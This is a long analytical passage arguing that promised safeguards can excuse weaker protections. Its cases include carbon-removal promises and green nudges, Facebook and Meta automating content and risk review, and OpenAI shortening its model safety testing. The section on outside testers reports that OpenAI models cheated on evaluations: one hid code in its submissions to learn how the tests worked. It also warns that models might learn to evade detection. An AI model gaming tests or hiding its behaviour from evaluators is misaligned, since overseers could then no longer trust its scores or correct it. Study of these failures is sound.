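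In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that AI safety is repeating errors from past disasters. AUC, or area under the curve, is a common score for how well a model separates one class of cases from another, such as harmful and harmless requests. In their view, safety depends on how technology, people and organisations interact, so a developer cannot establish it by testing parts separately. Parts that all work as designed can still cause an accident together. Their examples of these errors in AI include delegating safety to filters and guard models, and certifying a model instead of governing the whole system around it.

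The Therac machines support much of this argument. The same faulty code was harmless in one machine and lethal in another, so no test of the code alone could have revealed its danger. But the Therac-25 is weak evidence that sound parts can combine to cause harm, because its software was defective. Leveson and Turner consider the accidents unusual among computer-related accidents because coding errors played a part. Kroll and colleagues draw a different lesson from the case, that overconfidence led people to discount warnings.

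A closer parallel is Boeing's argument to regulators that a new subsystem on its 737 MAX 8 was safe because it had worked on a military tanker. The airliner's version differed in important ways that Boeing did not explain to pilots, and fatal accidents followed. A filter's record in one AI product may likewise be poor evidence that it will work in another product with different users or fewer human reviewers.

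Railway inspection supports the warning from Kroll and colleagues that a good score on one measure is not the same as safety. Such measures are still useful, because the FRA could not have set its limits without them. Kroll and colleagues do not dismiss technical improvements, but they draw their lessons mainly from disasters. Disasters cannot show how often a replacement succeeds, as one did in the MASAI screening trial.

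One of their positive examples resembles the FRA's approach. Technology companies that practise site reliability engineering, a method of keeping online services running, agree in advance how much failure they will tolerate and delay new features when they exceed that limit. Managers can often override it, whereas a railway that breaches the FRA's limit must restore its inspections. An AI developer that replaced human reviewers with an automated one could similarly commit to bringing them back if the automated reviewer missed too many harmful cases. To know when to do so, the developer would have to keep some people checking for the kinds of harm that the automated reviewer cannot detect.

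## Climate policy: carbon removal and the delay of emission cuts

The Therac-25's flawed software and the railways' sensors were already in use, but governments have planned climate policy around technologies that barely existed. The main one is greenhouse gas removal, which means taking carbon dioxide out of the air and storing it, for instance in new forests or deep underground. A country that expects to remove a tonne in 2060 can emit an extra tonne today and still appear to be on course for its target.

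Climate researchers call the danger mitigation deterrence, where mitigation means cutting emissions at their source. *Quantifying the potential scale of mitigation deterrence from greenhouse gas removal techniques* (McLaren, 2020) defines it as the prospect that introducing or merely considering another climate measure will reduce or delay those cuts. The AMDEG project's *Mitigation deterrence effects of GGRs* (2020) compares it to eating an extra doughnut after a healthy run. Mitigation deterrence resembles crowding out, but it can happen before the technology exists.

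### How future removal replaces present cuts

Much of the planning relies on integrated assessment models, which combine the economy, the energy system and the climate to find the cheapest way of meeting a target. These models discount future costs. At a discount rate of 5% a year, removing a tonne in 50 years for $300 counts as about $26 today, so it looks cheaper than cutting a tonne now for $100. When a model includes the option of removing carbon later, its cheapest plan will therefore often postpone cuts.

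McLaren gives an example from research on the European Union's plans to cut emissions to 80% below their 1990 level by 2050. The technology was bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS), in which a power station burns plants that absorbed carbon as they grew and then buries the carbon dioxide. The cheapest plan cut emissions by 78% in industry and 87% in buildings without BECCS, but by only 65% and 36% with it. Almost 90% of the carbon removal from BECCS replaced emission cuts elsewhere.

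The fixed target almost guarantees this, because anything cheap that counts towards it displaces something more expensive. In the spending model, a better filter likewise left the residual risk unchanged. Europe meets the same target for less money if BECCS works, but otherwise it is left with millions of poorly insulated buildings and decades of extra carbon in the air.

### Thirty years of promised technologies

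In *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets*, McLaren and Markusson trace this reliance back to the early 1990s. They divide the history into five phases, each with its own way of expressing the climate target and its own favoured technologies.

| Climate summit | How policymakers framed the target | Technologies they expected to help |
|---|---|---|
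| Rio, 1992 | Stable greenhouse gas concentrations | Nuclear power, energy efficiency, forests |
| Kyoto, 1997 | Percentage cuts by a given date | Efficiency, switching fuels, carbon capture at fossil-fuel plants |
| Copenhagen, 2009 | A maximum concentration, such as 450 parts per million | Carbon capture, with BECCS appearing in models |
| Durban, 2011, and Doha, 2012 | A total budget of emissions | Removal, mainly through BECCS |
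| Paris, 2015 | A maximum temperature rise | More removal, including machines that filter the air |

Supporters of carbon capture and storage (CCS) said it could eliminate up to 90% of emissions from fossil-fuel power plants. Modellers adopted it widely because it allowed a slower and cheaper move away from coal. But CCS got little further than research facilities in that period, and in 2020 McLaren and Markusson still considered its contribution negligible.

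BECCS needs the same capture equipment as CCS, yet it became more important in the models as CCS disappointed. Emissions had kept rising, and modellers could hardly meet the agreed limits without removing carbon later. BECCS was also easier to model than other kinds of removal. McLaren and Markusson see this as a recurring sequence in which a technology enters the models as a way to make the target cheaper to meet, governments delay other measures, and the target then can't be met without the technology.

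They don't accuse anyone of planning this. Scientists may make a promise in good faith, and the delay may become visible only in hindsight. Slow policy also led modelers to include carbon removal in their models, and the prospect of removal then made slow policy easier to defend.

It is hard to know how much governments would have done without the promises, because emission cuts are expensive and unpopular anyway, and McLaren and Markusson have no comparison country where nobody promised anything. Their examples come mainly from Britain. They also acknowledge that CCS stalled for other reasons, including high costs, public opposition and the fall in investment after the financial crisis. Their history is stronger evidence that plans kept depending on undelivered technology than that the technology delayed emission cuts.

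### An estimate of the extra warming

McLaren has tried to estimate how much harm mitigation deterrence could do by 2100 if the world aims to limit warming to 1.5 °C. He adds up three amounts of carbon.

The first comes from removal that replaces emission cuts and then fails. Scenarios from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) rely on removing 71–281 billion tonnes of carbon by 2100, and another set of models goes up to 327 billion. McLaren assumes that 70% of the promised removal replaces emission cuts and then never happens. This would add 50–229 billion tonnes of carbon to the atmosphere.

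Removal projects can also cause emissions. Companies may pump captured carbon dioxide into old oilfields to force out more oil. By McLaren's figures, this stores 82 kg of carbon per barrel of oil but releases 117–155 kg. Growing crops for BECCS may push farming onto forest or other carbon-rich land. He puts these side effects at 25–134 billion tonnes in total.

The last amount is for what McLaren calls imagined offsets. In his example, volunteers plant trees that should absorb 100 tonnes of carbon. The volunteers, the organisers, the landowner and a company that buys credits for the trees may each feel entitled to emit 100 tonnes, though at most one of them is right. Similarly, many companies and governments could each expect future removal to cover their own emissions, and together expect more removal than anyone could deliver.

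To estimate this, McLaren looks at emission cuts that would cost more than $100 per tonne of carbon dioxide, because advocates often claim that removal will cost less. These cuts total about 543 billion tonnes of carbon. He subtracts the 80–176 billion tonnes that the world may still emit and the 71–281 billion already assigned to removal, and treats the whole remainder, 182–297 billion tonnes, as at risk.

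| Source of extra carbon (billion tonnes) | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal that replaces cuts and fails | 50 | 156 | 229 |
| Side effects of removal | 25 | 71 | 134 |
| Imagined offsets | 297 | 216 | 182 |
| Total | 371 | 444 | 545 |

The imagined offsets shrink from left to right because the more emission cuts removal has officially replaced, the fewer remain for anyone to abandon. McLaren converts the totals into warming using the IPCC's range for how strongly temperature responds to carbon. The extra warming is 0.6–0.9 °C at the middle of that range and 0.9–1.4 °C at the top, hence his headline figure of "up to 1.4 °C".

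None of these steps measures how anyone responded to a promise of removal. The 70% comes from comparing model scenarios, and one of McLaren's methods gave results from 35% to 84%. McLaren assumes that removal fails completely, and defends this by pointing to decades of unfulfilled promises about fusion power. He also assumes that every expensive cut is at risk. The first two rows seem to conflict, because removal that never gets built can't cause side effects. McLaren answers that companies might build removal projects on a large scale and then find that the carbon doesn't stay stored.

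He calls the result a plausible worst case and leaves out ways in which removal might encourage emission cuts. Less extreme assumptions make the estimate much smaller. If half the promised removal failed, half the side effects occurred and people abandoned a quarter of the expensive cuts, the central total would drop from 444 to about 168 billion tonnes, and the extra warming at the middle of the IPCC's range would drop from 0.7 °C to about 0.3 °C. Those fractions are invented, but nobody has measured the real ones yet, so the estimate is most useful as a reason to measure them.

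### A cheap measure next to a carbon tax

Part of the argument is that an easy option weakens support for a harder one, which experiments can test. David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein published six such experiments in 2019. They asked people to imagine being policymakers deciding on a carbon tax, usually $40 per ton. Some could also choose a "nudge", a measure that steers people without forcing them. The nudge would automatically enrol households in a renewable-energy plan but let them opt out. These participants could choose both the tax and the nudge.

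In some of the experiments, participants considered the two measures together. In others, they decided on one before hearing about the other.

| People compared | What varied | Support for the tax without the nudge, or before it | Support for the tax with the nudge, or after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 201 online participants | Whether the nudge was on offer | 70% | 55% |
| 401 online participants | The same | 72% | 63% |
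| 399 online participants, with the tax's costs emphasised | The same | 46% | 38% |
| 402 online participants, costs emphasised | The same | 45% | 26% |
| 400 online participants, costs emphasised | Whether a retirement-savings nudge was on offer | 44% | 44% |
| 409 online participants | Which measure came first | 61% | 43% |
| 321 alumni of a public policy school | The same | 76% | 59% |
| 379 online participants | The same | 70% | 60% |

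Three of the smaller differences, in the second, third and last rows, were not statistically significant on their own. But every green nudge reduced support, by an average of 0.30 standard deviations across the climate experiments (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.37). The retirement-savings nudge had no effect on support for the carbon tax, so people weren't simply reluctant to approve two policies. When the researchers paired that nudge with higher social security taxes, it reduced support for those taxes from 59% to 41%.

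More than half the alumni who took part held or had held jobs that influenced public policy, and the effect appeared among them too. The nudge reduced support for the costlier tax, but considering the tax first did not make people less willing to approve the nudge.

In the last experiment, two kinds of information removed the effect. Support for the tax was 60% when people considered the nudge first, 72% if they had also learned that the nudge would do very little about emissions, and 73% if they had learned that revenue from the tax could reduce other taxes. Neither piece of information significantly changed support for the nudge, so being honest about a weak measure's limits need not reduce support for it.

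Participants generally rated the nudge at least as effective as the tax, although the tax would reduce emissions far more. This mistake can't fully explain why support for the tax fell, because it also fell among people who knew that the tax was more effective. Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein suggest that the nudge gives people false hope of solving the problem without much cost. All the decisions were hypothetical, and the research measured support for a policy rather than what governments do.

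### When people learn about geoengineering

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, for example by spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere, but it would not remove carbon dioxide. Several studies have found no drop in people's willingness to cut emissions after they learn about it, which is evidence against the idea that any technological alternative weakens people's resolve.

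Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2015), in *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*, gave 658 Germans €10 each to keep or spend on carbon offsets. Each €1 offset paid for a 50 kg reduction in carbon dioxide. People who had read only about climate change bought 4.0 offsets on average, and those who had also read about aerosol injection bought 4.6. A third group read a longer text about climate change and bought 4.2, which suggests that the amount of reading made little difference.

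In the raw data, these differences were not significant. After adjusting for attitudes and other characteristics, Merk and colleagues found that the information about spraying raised purchases by about 0.8 offsets. The increase came mostly from people who thought spraying would be largely ineffective or who couldn't judge it. Those who thought it would work bought about as many as before. Merk and colleagues conclude that people saw spraying as a threat and cut emissions to make it less likely.

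*Does solar geoengineering crowd out climate change mitigation efforts?* (Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues, 2021) asked 1,571 adults in the United States to vote on a hypothetical carbon tax of $15 per ton. The tax was supported by 68.7% of people who had been given information about solar geoengineering and 65.5% of those who had not. The difference was significant only after statistical adjustment. It appeared among people who favour equality and collective responsibility, but not among those who favour hierarchy or individualism.

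Both adjustments are questionable because they use answers that participants gave after reading about geoengineering. If the reading changed those answers, adjusting for them can distort the comparison. The unadjusted American figures are compatible with anything from a fall of about 1 percentage point to a rise of about 8, which leaves an increase uncertain but rules out anything close to the 15-point drop in the first nudge experiment.

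Later studies reached similar conclusions. Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy (2026) ran a laboratory game that varied how well solar geoengineering worked and how certain its effects were. Players generally cooperated more on emission cuts when geoengineering was available. A 2024 survey of 2,509 Americans found no significant effect on average support for emission cuts, and a Facebook experiment with about 340,000 people found little effect in either direction unless the messages or messengers were extreme.

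### Why the results differ

Part of the difference lies in how the alternative sounds. Automatic enrolment in a green energy plan sounds cheap and harmless, whereas spraying particles into the sky alarms many people. People may react to carbon removal more as they do to automatic enrolment. Cherry and colleagues cite one study in which learning about carbon removal reduced support for emission cuts, and another in which solar geoengineering had the same effect when researchers presented it as a major solution. The reassuring results about solar geoengineering may therefore be weak evidence about carbon removal, and weaker still about an AI company's filter, which nobody is likely to fear.

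The incentive to delay emission cuts also depends on who decides. A German with €10 to spend gains little by pretending that future technology will solve the problem, but a steel company can put off years of expensive investment, and a minister can promise a distant target without closing a factory before the next election. Merk and colleagues say their result doesn't settle whether policymakers or interest groups would do less to cut emissions. None of the experiments described here tested actual decisions by companies or governments.

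The prospect of carbon removal can deter emission cuts without changing anyone's mind about the climate. If traders expect removal to be cheap, the price of permits in a carbon market can fall, which gives factory owners less reason to cut emissions even if they have never heard of BECCS. A survey of attitudes would not detect this effect. The best evidence on governments is still McLaren and Markusson's history, which covers the relevant decision-makers but cannot isolate the effect of expected removal from other causes of delay.

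Finally, inspectors can measure how much carbon a working removal plant stores, and a regulator can allow that many tonnes of emissions and no more. The performance of a promised technology can only be estimated, often by people who want it to succeed, and several companies can rely on the same promise at once. Accurate information could correct people's expectations of the green energy nudge because its small effect was known. Nobody can supply equivalent information about a technology that hasn't been built.

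### Separate targets for cuts and removal

Markusson and McLaren argue that the world has little hope of meeting its climate targets without carbon removal, but that relying on it is likely to allow further delay in cutting emissions. McLaren supports a proposal to set separate targets and incentives for emission cuts and for removal, so that progress on one cannot be used to excuse failure on the other. He compares this separation to the barriers that stop one part of a financial firm from sharing information with another.

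A country that emits 100 units a year and has a single net target of 20 might plan to cut 50 units and remove 30. Separate targets for cuts and removal might instead require it to cut 70 and remove 10. Both plans reach 20 if all the removal works. If only a third of it works, net emissions are 40 under the first plan and about 27 under the second. The drawback of separate targets is that the country makes some cuts that cheap removal would have made unnecessary. Like the minimum spending rule described earlier, separate targets limit crowding out without requiring anyone to know how good the new technique is.

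Some governments use a single net target but limit how much of it removal can meet. Sweden's 2017 climate framework aimed for net zero by 2045 but required domestic emissions to fall by at least 85% from their 1990 level, which left a limited share for removal and other measures. Under the European Climate Law of 2021, net removals can contribute at most 225 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent to the EU's 2030 target. Under either kind of limit, a government that expects removal to arrive later can still set a weaker target for cuts.

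McLaren also recommends monitoring stored carbon better and paying companies for storing carbon rather than for capturing it, so that they can't earn money from carbon that soon returns to the air. He suggests supporting several removal techniques in case one fails. It would also help if modellers ruled out scenarios that exceed the temperature limit and rely on removal to bring the temperature back down.

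### Permission before proof

The clearest case of a promise changing a decision is the approval of "carbon capture ready" coal plants. Green Alliance's *Wishful thinking about carbon removal is slowing down climate action* (2020) reports that, for years, authorities approved new coal plants on the condition that they were ready for carbon capture and storage (CCS). A plant could meet that condition without capturing any carbon.

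A hypothetical plant emits 5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year for 40 years, or 200 million tonnes in total. If its owner installs equipment after ten years that captures 90% of emissions, the total falls to 65 million. With a one-in-four chance that the equipment arrives on time and a three-in-four chance that it never arrives, the expected total is about 166 million tonnes, more than two and a half times the 65 million that the permit's supporters had in mind. A permit that required working capture equipment from the first day would have put the risk of failure on the owner instead of the climate.

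In McLaren and Markusson's history, governments repeatedly relaxed or postponed commitments when a technology was announced, years before anyone had shown that it worked at the necessary scale. By the time the technology fell short, the power plants were running and had already emitted carbon. An AI developer takes a similar risk if it loosens a rule because it expects a planned safeguard to work. It can usually restore the rule faster than a country can replace a power plant, but it can't recall a model whose weights it has already published.

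## Automated review in place of human review

In November 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company expected the systems it was building to "proactively detect the vast majority of problematic content" by the end of 2019, according to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures. In 2019, Facebook was also looking for ways to spend less on human review of hate speech.

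### Facebook's hate-speech classifiers

In 2016, Facebook relied mainly on users to report hate speech, and reviewers judged the reported posts. It later built classifiers to find such posts before anyone reported them. In *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021), Guy Rosen, Facebook's vice-president of integrity, explained how the company used them. If the system was confident enough that a post broke the rules, Facebook removed it automatically. If the system was less certain, Facebook might show the post to fewer people, stop recommending the group or person behind it, or send it to a reviewer. Rosen said Facebook set a high threshold for automatic removal because a lower one would mean also removing posts that described or condemned hate speech.

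Classifiers can help reviewers by flagging posts that nobody has reported. In 2019, however, Facebook cut the time reviewers spent on users' complaints about hate speech and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints. The Wall Street Journal revealed this in October 2021, citing internal documents, according to Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*. The cut left Facebook more dependent on AI to enforce its rules.

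Other internal documents suggest that cost was the reason. *As hate content spiked, cost cuts at Facebook hit its review team* (The Indian Express) quotes a strategy note that put spending on hate content review at over $2 million a week. Facebook planned to cut the cost of that review capacity by 15% by the end of June 2019, partly "to fund new initiatives".

A second note, from August 2019, called hate speech "clearly the most expensive problem" in content moderation, because Facebook needed reviewers all over the world who spoke the local language. According to Thalen, in *Leaked docs show how Facebook tries to keep costs down*, Facebook spent about three-quarters of the money reacting to hate speech rather than looking for it. The note's options for saving money included reviewing fewer user reports, ignoring complaints that seemed "benign" and making it harder to appeal. Its writer thought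 cost reductions were coming "no matter what we do".

Facebook replied that the document did not advocate budget cuts, that the company had made none, and that its teams spent more hours on hate speech every year. This doesn't contradict the Journal's report, since total hours can rise while the hours spent on users' complaints fall. Some of the savings may also have been sensible, because if most complaints of a certain kind concern posts that break no rule, reviewers can do more good elsewhere.

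### What Facebook's figures measured

The Journal and Facebook used different figures to describe how well the classifiers worked.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of hate-speech views that came from posts the automated systems removed | 2% (mid-2019) | 3–5% (March 2021) |
| Share of removed hate speech that Facebook found before users reported it | 23.6% (when it began publishing the figure) | Over 97% (October 2021) |
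| Share of all content views that were views of hate speech | Just under 0.1% (three quarters earlier) | About 0.05% (October 2021) |

The first measure best indicates what the classifiers could do without reviewers. The senior engineer who made the 2019 estimate thought it would be very difficult to exceed 10–20% in the short to medium term without a major change of strategy. He also wrote that Facebook might never have a model that caught "even a majority of integrity harms". For violence and incitement, the 2021 estimate was 0.6%.

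These estimates cover only the automated systems. The leaked figures don't show that the classifiers matched human reviewers before Facebook cut back on human review of complaints, and one of its own engineers clearly doubted that they did. If the reviewers had been catching even less, the classifiers would have been the better of two poor safeguards.

The second measure, the proactive rate, can improve even if the classifiers don't. Suppose Facebook removes 80 posts that its classifiers found and 20 that users reported, so the rate is 80%. If reviewers then handle only a quarter of the complaints, Facebook still removes the first 80 posts but only 5 of the other 20. The rate rises to 94%, and 15 more hateful posts stay up. The Journal reported that the 2019 changes inflated the technology's apparent success in Facebook's public statistics.

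Similar confusion surrounded a figure Zuckerberg gave Congress in 2020. He testified that Facebook removed 94% of the hate speech it found, but its researchers estimated that it removed less than 5% of all hate speech, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021). Both could be true, because the first figure counts only the hate speech Facebook found.

Rosen agreed that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing". He argued that the right measure is the third, prevalence, because it counts the hate speech people see and includes the effect of showing doubtful posts to fewer people. Suppose people would see 10 hateful posts in every 10,000 views if Facebook did nothing. Removing posts that account for 5% of those hateful views leaves 9.5. Showing the remaining posts half as often leaves about 4.8, so prevalence falls by about half even though Facebook removed very little.

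Prevalence is therefore a good measure of users' exposure, though it counts a threat seen only by its intended victim as a single view. It is a poor measure of whether classifiers can replace reviewers, because it also reflects the reviewers' work and how much hate speech people post. Rosen credited improved AI with "a significant portion" of the fall in prevalence but did not separate the causes. The fall also came well after the 2019 cut, so it could not have been evidence for making that cut. Cost explains the cut better than the classifiers' performance does.

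### Meta's product risk reviews

By 2025 Meta, Facebook's parent company, was automating the work of another group of reviewers, who assessed whether new features for Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp could violate privacy, harm children or spread misleading content. People had done almost all of these reviews, and a feature could not reach billions of users without their approval.

Meta planned to automate up to 90% of the reviews, according to internal documents obtained by the American broadcaster NPR (Allyn and Bond, 2025, *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*). Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire about its project. In most cases, an AI system then gives an "instant decision" that identifies the risks and lists requirements to deal with them. Once the team confirms that it has met these requirements, it can launch the product. A person may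 review projects that involve new risks or on which the team wants more feedback, but the product team now decides whether to ask for a human review.

Meta told NPR that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that people would still handle "novel and complex issues", and that it audited automated decisions. NPR's documents showed that Meta was also considering automation for sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Meta's statement may still be accurate, because many decisions about a sensitive subject can be routine. But someone has to recognise which decisions are routine before anyone examines them closely.

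In an interview with IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, complained of "unfortunate mischaracterizations" in NPR's report. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," he said. He described a system that applies rules written by people, such as when a product must delete data, and sends anything it flags or cannot cover to a person. However, he confirmed NPR's account of the questionnaire and the instant decision. The two sides disagreed mainly about whether applying such rules counts as making a decision and how often a person sees the result.

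Even with perfect rules, the system depends on the information the product team provides. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta judges their teams partly on how quickly they launch products. He said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks".

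Suppose Meta conducts 20,000 reviews a year and automates 18,000 of them. If 1% of the projects in the automated reviews have a serious risk that the questionnaire does not reveal, 180 risky projects go ahead without human review. An audit of a random 5% of automated decisions would include about nine of these projects. Meta might learn from those nine that the questionnaire has a problem, but most of the other 171 would already be in use.

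Meta's plan made an exception for the European Union. An internal announcement said that Meta's European headquarters in Ireland would continue to make decisions about products and user data in the EU, which NPR thought might partly insulate European users from the changes. EU rules on online platforms could explain the exception, so it doesn't show that Meta distrusted its own system. It also doesn't establish how many reviews people would carry out in Europe.

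### Fewer reviewers

In October 2025, Meta cut jobs in the division that handles these risks, reportedly more than 100 of them, according to Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*. Molla's *Meta says it’s replacing jobs with tech in new round of layoffs* quotes Michel Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for product, telling staff that automation had produced "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes". He wrote that Meta therefore no longer needed as many roles in some areas.

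Protti therefore claimed that the new process was better than the old one. Meta had begun expanding the new process in April and May, so by the time of the cuts it had about five months of experience with it, and perhaps some audit results. But neither the memo nor Meta's public statement gave the number of risks that human reviewers and the automated process had each missed.

Protti (2026) gave a fuller account the following March in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*. Meta conducts tens of thousands of reviews a year, and its experts had often spent hours gathering information and filling in standard forms. The AI can fill in forms, find relevant legal requirements and scan projects for problems while engineers are still writing the code. In most cases it does "a first pass", and experts check its work for accuracy. This sounds closer to a triage test than to a full replacement.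 Finding problems earlier is also an advantage over a review just before launch.

However, Protti also wrote that Meta wanted manual processes to be "the fallback — not the default". He did not give the share of reviews that experts check, the AI's error rate or an error level at which Meta would bring people back, like the one the railway waiver sets for track inspections. The public evidence therefore doesn't show that the system matched the reviewers before Meta cut their jobs.

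Speed and competition explain the switch at least as well as accuracy does. NPR linked it to a wider push to move faster against rivals such as TikTok, Snap and OpenAI. In October, a Meta spokesperson said the restructuring would help the company "innovate faster while maintaining high compliance standards" (Thubron, *Meta openly links fresh layoffs to AI-driven automation*). Automation still mattered, because without it Meta would have struggled to speed up tens of thousands of reviews a year with fewer people.

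### Language models as moderators

Meta was also handing more of its content moderation to language models, which can apply a written policy to a post. In a May 2025 quarterly report, which Allyn and Bond quoted, Meta wrote that these models were beginning to outperform people in some policy areas. It also used them to screen out posts that almost certainly broke no rules, so human reviewers could concentrate on the rest.

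In March 2026, Meta announced that it would reduce its use of outside companies for moderation over the next few years. According to Social Media Today's *Meta replaces moderation staff with AI, expands access to AI support bot*, Meta promised to deploy the new AI systems "once we've seen them consistently perform better than our current methods". It is right to gather this evidence before making the cuts.

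*Rối loạn bên trong bộ phận kiểm duyệt nội dung của Meta*, published by Báo Hà Tĩnh, cites a June report in the Financial Times that language models had already replaced about 50% of manual moderation requests at Meta, and that the company hoped to exceed 90% for some kinds of content by the end of the year. In November, The Guardian reported that employees described "skeleton teams" after layoffs had cut some groups by half or two-thirds. The employees said the automated tools struggled with nuance, especially outside English, and removed legitimate posts (*Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026)). Critics in 2021 had made the opposite complaint, that Facebook's classifiers removed too little.

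Meta answered that in its tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and caught 10% more violations. Meta did not provide a direct comparison like this with human reviewers for its risk reviews. If the results hold in real use, the case for replacing many moderators is good. But the average can improve while results get worse for some users. Suppose people make 90 mistakes in 9,000 decisions about English posts and 10 mistakes in 1,000 decisions about posts in other languages. If an AI makes 67 mistakes on the English posts and 20 on the others, the total falls 13%, from 100 to 87, but mistakes on posts in other languages double.

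Test results for each language would help settle the dispute. So would the dates of the tests, since Meta promised to test before it replaced anyone. The number of complaints is weaker evidence. The monitoring group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. Some of that rise could come from more users reporting takedowns to the group, or from major political events, and the count does not separate mistaken takedowns from justified ones.

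Cost was again an important motive. In 2026, Meta planned to lay off 10% of its workforce, about 8,000 people, to help offset its huge investment in AI, according to Reporter.gr's *Οι τεχνολογικοί κολοσσοί ορίζουν το μέλλον της εργασίας*. The accuracy of Meta's moderation software doesn't easily explain cuts across the whole company. Better software may have influenced which moderators Meta felt it could cut, but the company would probably have looked for savings anyway.

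### OpenAI's shorter model tests

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, testers had up to six months to look for dangerous abilities. According to Windows Central, a person familiar with the work said testers found some of these only after two months. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that staff and outside groups now had just days for such tests. Eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that testing had become less thorough and had fewer resources (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025)). The next model due for release was o3, a more capable model than GPT-4. One tester called the change "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

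The report also raised doubts about which models OpenAI was testing. OpenAI had committed to fine-tuning a model, meaning training it further on selected data, to test whether someone could make it more useful for purposes such as building biological weapons. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, it had done this only with older, less capable models. Testers also sometimes received "checkpoints", unfinished versions that OpenAI continued to develop, though OpenAI said these were nearly identical to the final models.

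OpenAI attributed the shorter schedule partly to more efficient, automated tests. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Four days after the Financial Times report, OpenAI published a new version of its safety framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it had built automated evaluations to "keep up with this faster cadence". Experts would still do "deep dives" to check that these evaluations measured the right things.

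OpenAI describes one such evaluation in o3's safety report. It gives the model a set of requests for harmful content, and an automated grader checks whether each answer violates OpenAI's policy. A second set contains harder requests. OpenAI also includes harmless questions, such as how to translate a sentence about bombs into Spanish, to test whether the model refuses too much.

An automated refusal test is far faster than human review, and asking every model the same questions makes them easy to compare. But the test covers only the kinds of request that someone thought to include. It also measures whether a model refuses, while a fine-tuning test measures what the model could do if someone trained it not to refuse. Better refusal tests therefore can't replace fine-tuning tests.

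Automation also has to save a lot of time to make up for such a short schedule. Suppose testers have a 10% chance each week of discovering a particular hidden danger. Over 26 weeks, they have about a 94% chance of finding it. If automation raises the weekly chance to 50%, a one-week test still misses the danger half the time. A small update to a model that people have already examined may need much less than six months of testing, but OpenAI has not shown that this was true of o3.

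In its public explanation, OpenAI did not compare what automated tests and longer human tests find in the same model. Competition explains the short deadline better than automation does. The Financial Times's sources said OpenAI wanted to keep up with rivals such as Meta, Google and xAI, and automated tests made it easier to do so. The new framework also allowed OpenAI to adjust its safeguard requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to acknowledge the change publicly and conclude that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

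### What outside testers have reported

METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, supported part of the account on the record. It said it had received an early version of GPT-4.5 a week before the model's release in February 2025. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time* reported METR's statement that it had evaluated o3 "in a relatively short time" with only simple tools around the model. METR still noticed that o3 tended to manipulate tests in its favour, so a short test can find important problems.

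Later reports describe METR's access in more detail than its schedule. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, in November 2025, METR relied partly on OpenAI's assurances about how it had trained the model, which METR did not verify independently. For GPT-5.6 Sol, in June 2026, METR (2026) reports that OpenAI provided the final model, as well as a version without guardrails and the model's raw reasoning. This was better than testing an unfinished version, but METR did not state how long it had, and it remains unclear whether testers now get more time than they did in April 2025.

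The same two evaluations show how much an automated score can depend on human judgement. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would take. Models sometimes cheat by exploiting a flaw in the test, so METR has to decide how to treat those attempts.

| Model | Time horizon if cheating counts as failure | Time horizon if cheating counts as success |
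|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 hours 42 minutes | 3 hours 50 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 hours | More than 270 hours |

The choice changed the older model's result by about 40%, which did not affect METR's conclusion. It changed the newer model's result by a factor of more than 20, and METR did not consider any of its figures for that model robust. Sol had hidden code in its submissions to reveal how the tests worked. A developer that let software do all the scoring could badly misjudge such a model unless someone checked how it had reached its answers.

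METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, relying partly on other test results that OpenAI shared. It was also reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported misbehaviour by the model. But METR warned that future models might appear better behaved because they had learned to avoid detection. Ruling that out would require deep access to a developer's internal systems, so more time for tests before release would not be enough.

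## Filters and age checks as grounds for looser rules

Meta and OpenAI used automation to reduce human work on reviews and tests. A safety tool can also lead a company to relax a rule about what its product may do, as OpenAI planned to do with ChatGPT. Anthropic instead added a filter alongside its other requirements. The company later dropped an important safety commitment, but the filter doesn't account for that decision.

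### OpenAI's plan for adult users

Altman wrote on 14 October 2025 that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" because of concerns about mental health, but that new tools now let the company "safely relax the restrictions in most cases". Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* reports that users would get more control over the chatbot's tone within weeks, including the option to have it act like a friend, and that erotica for verified adults would follow around December.

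OpenAI had begun to loosen its rules months earlier. In February 2025, it changed its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, to permit written erotica in appropriate contexts. *Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that OpenAI called this a move away from "AI paternalism".

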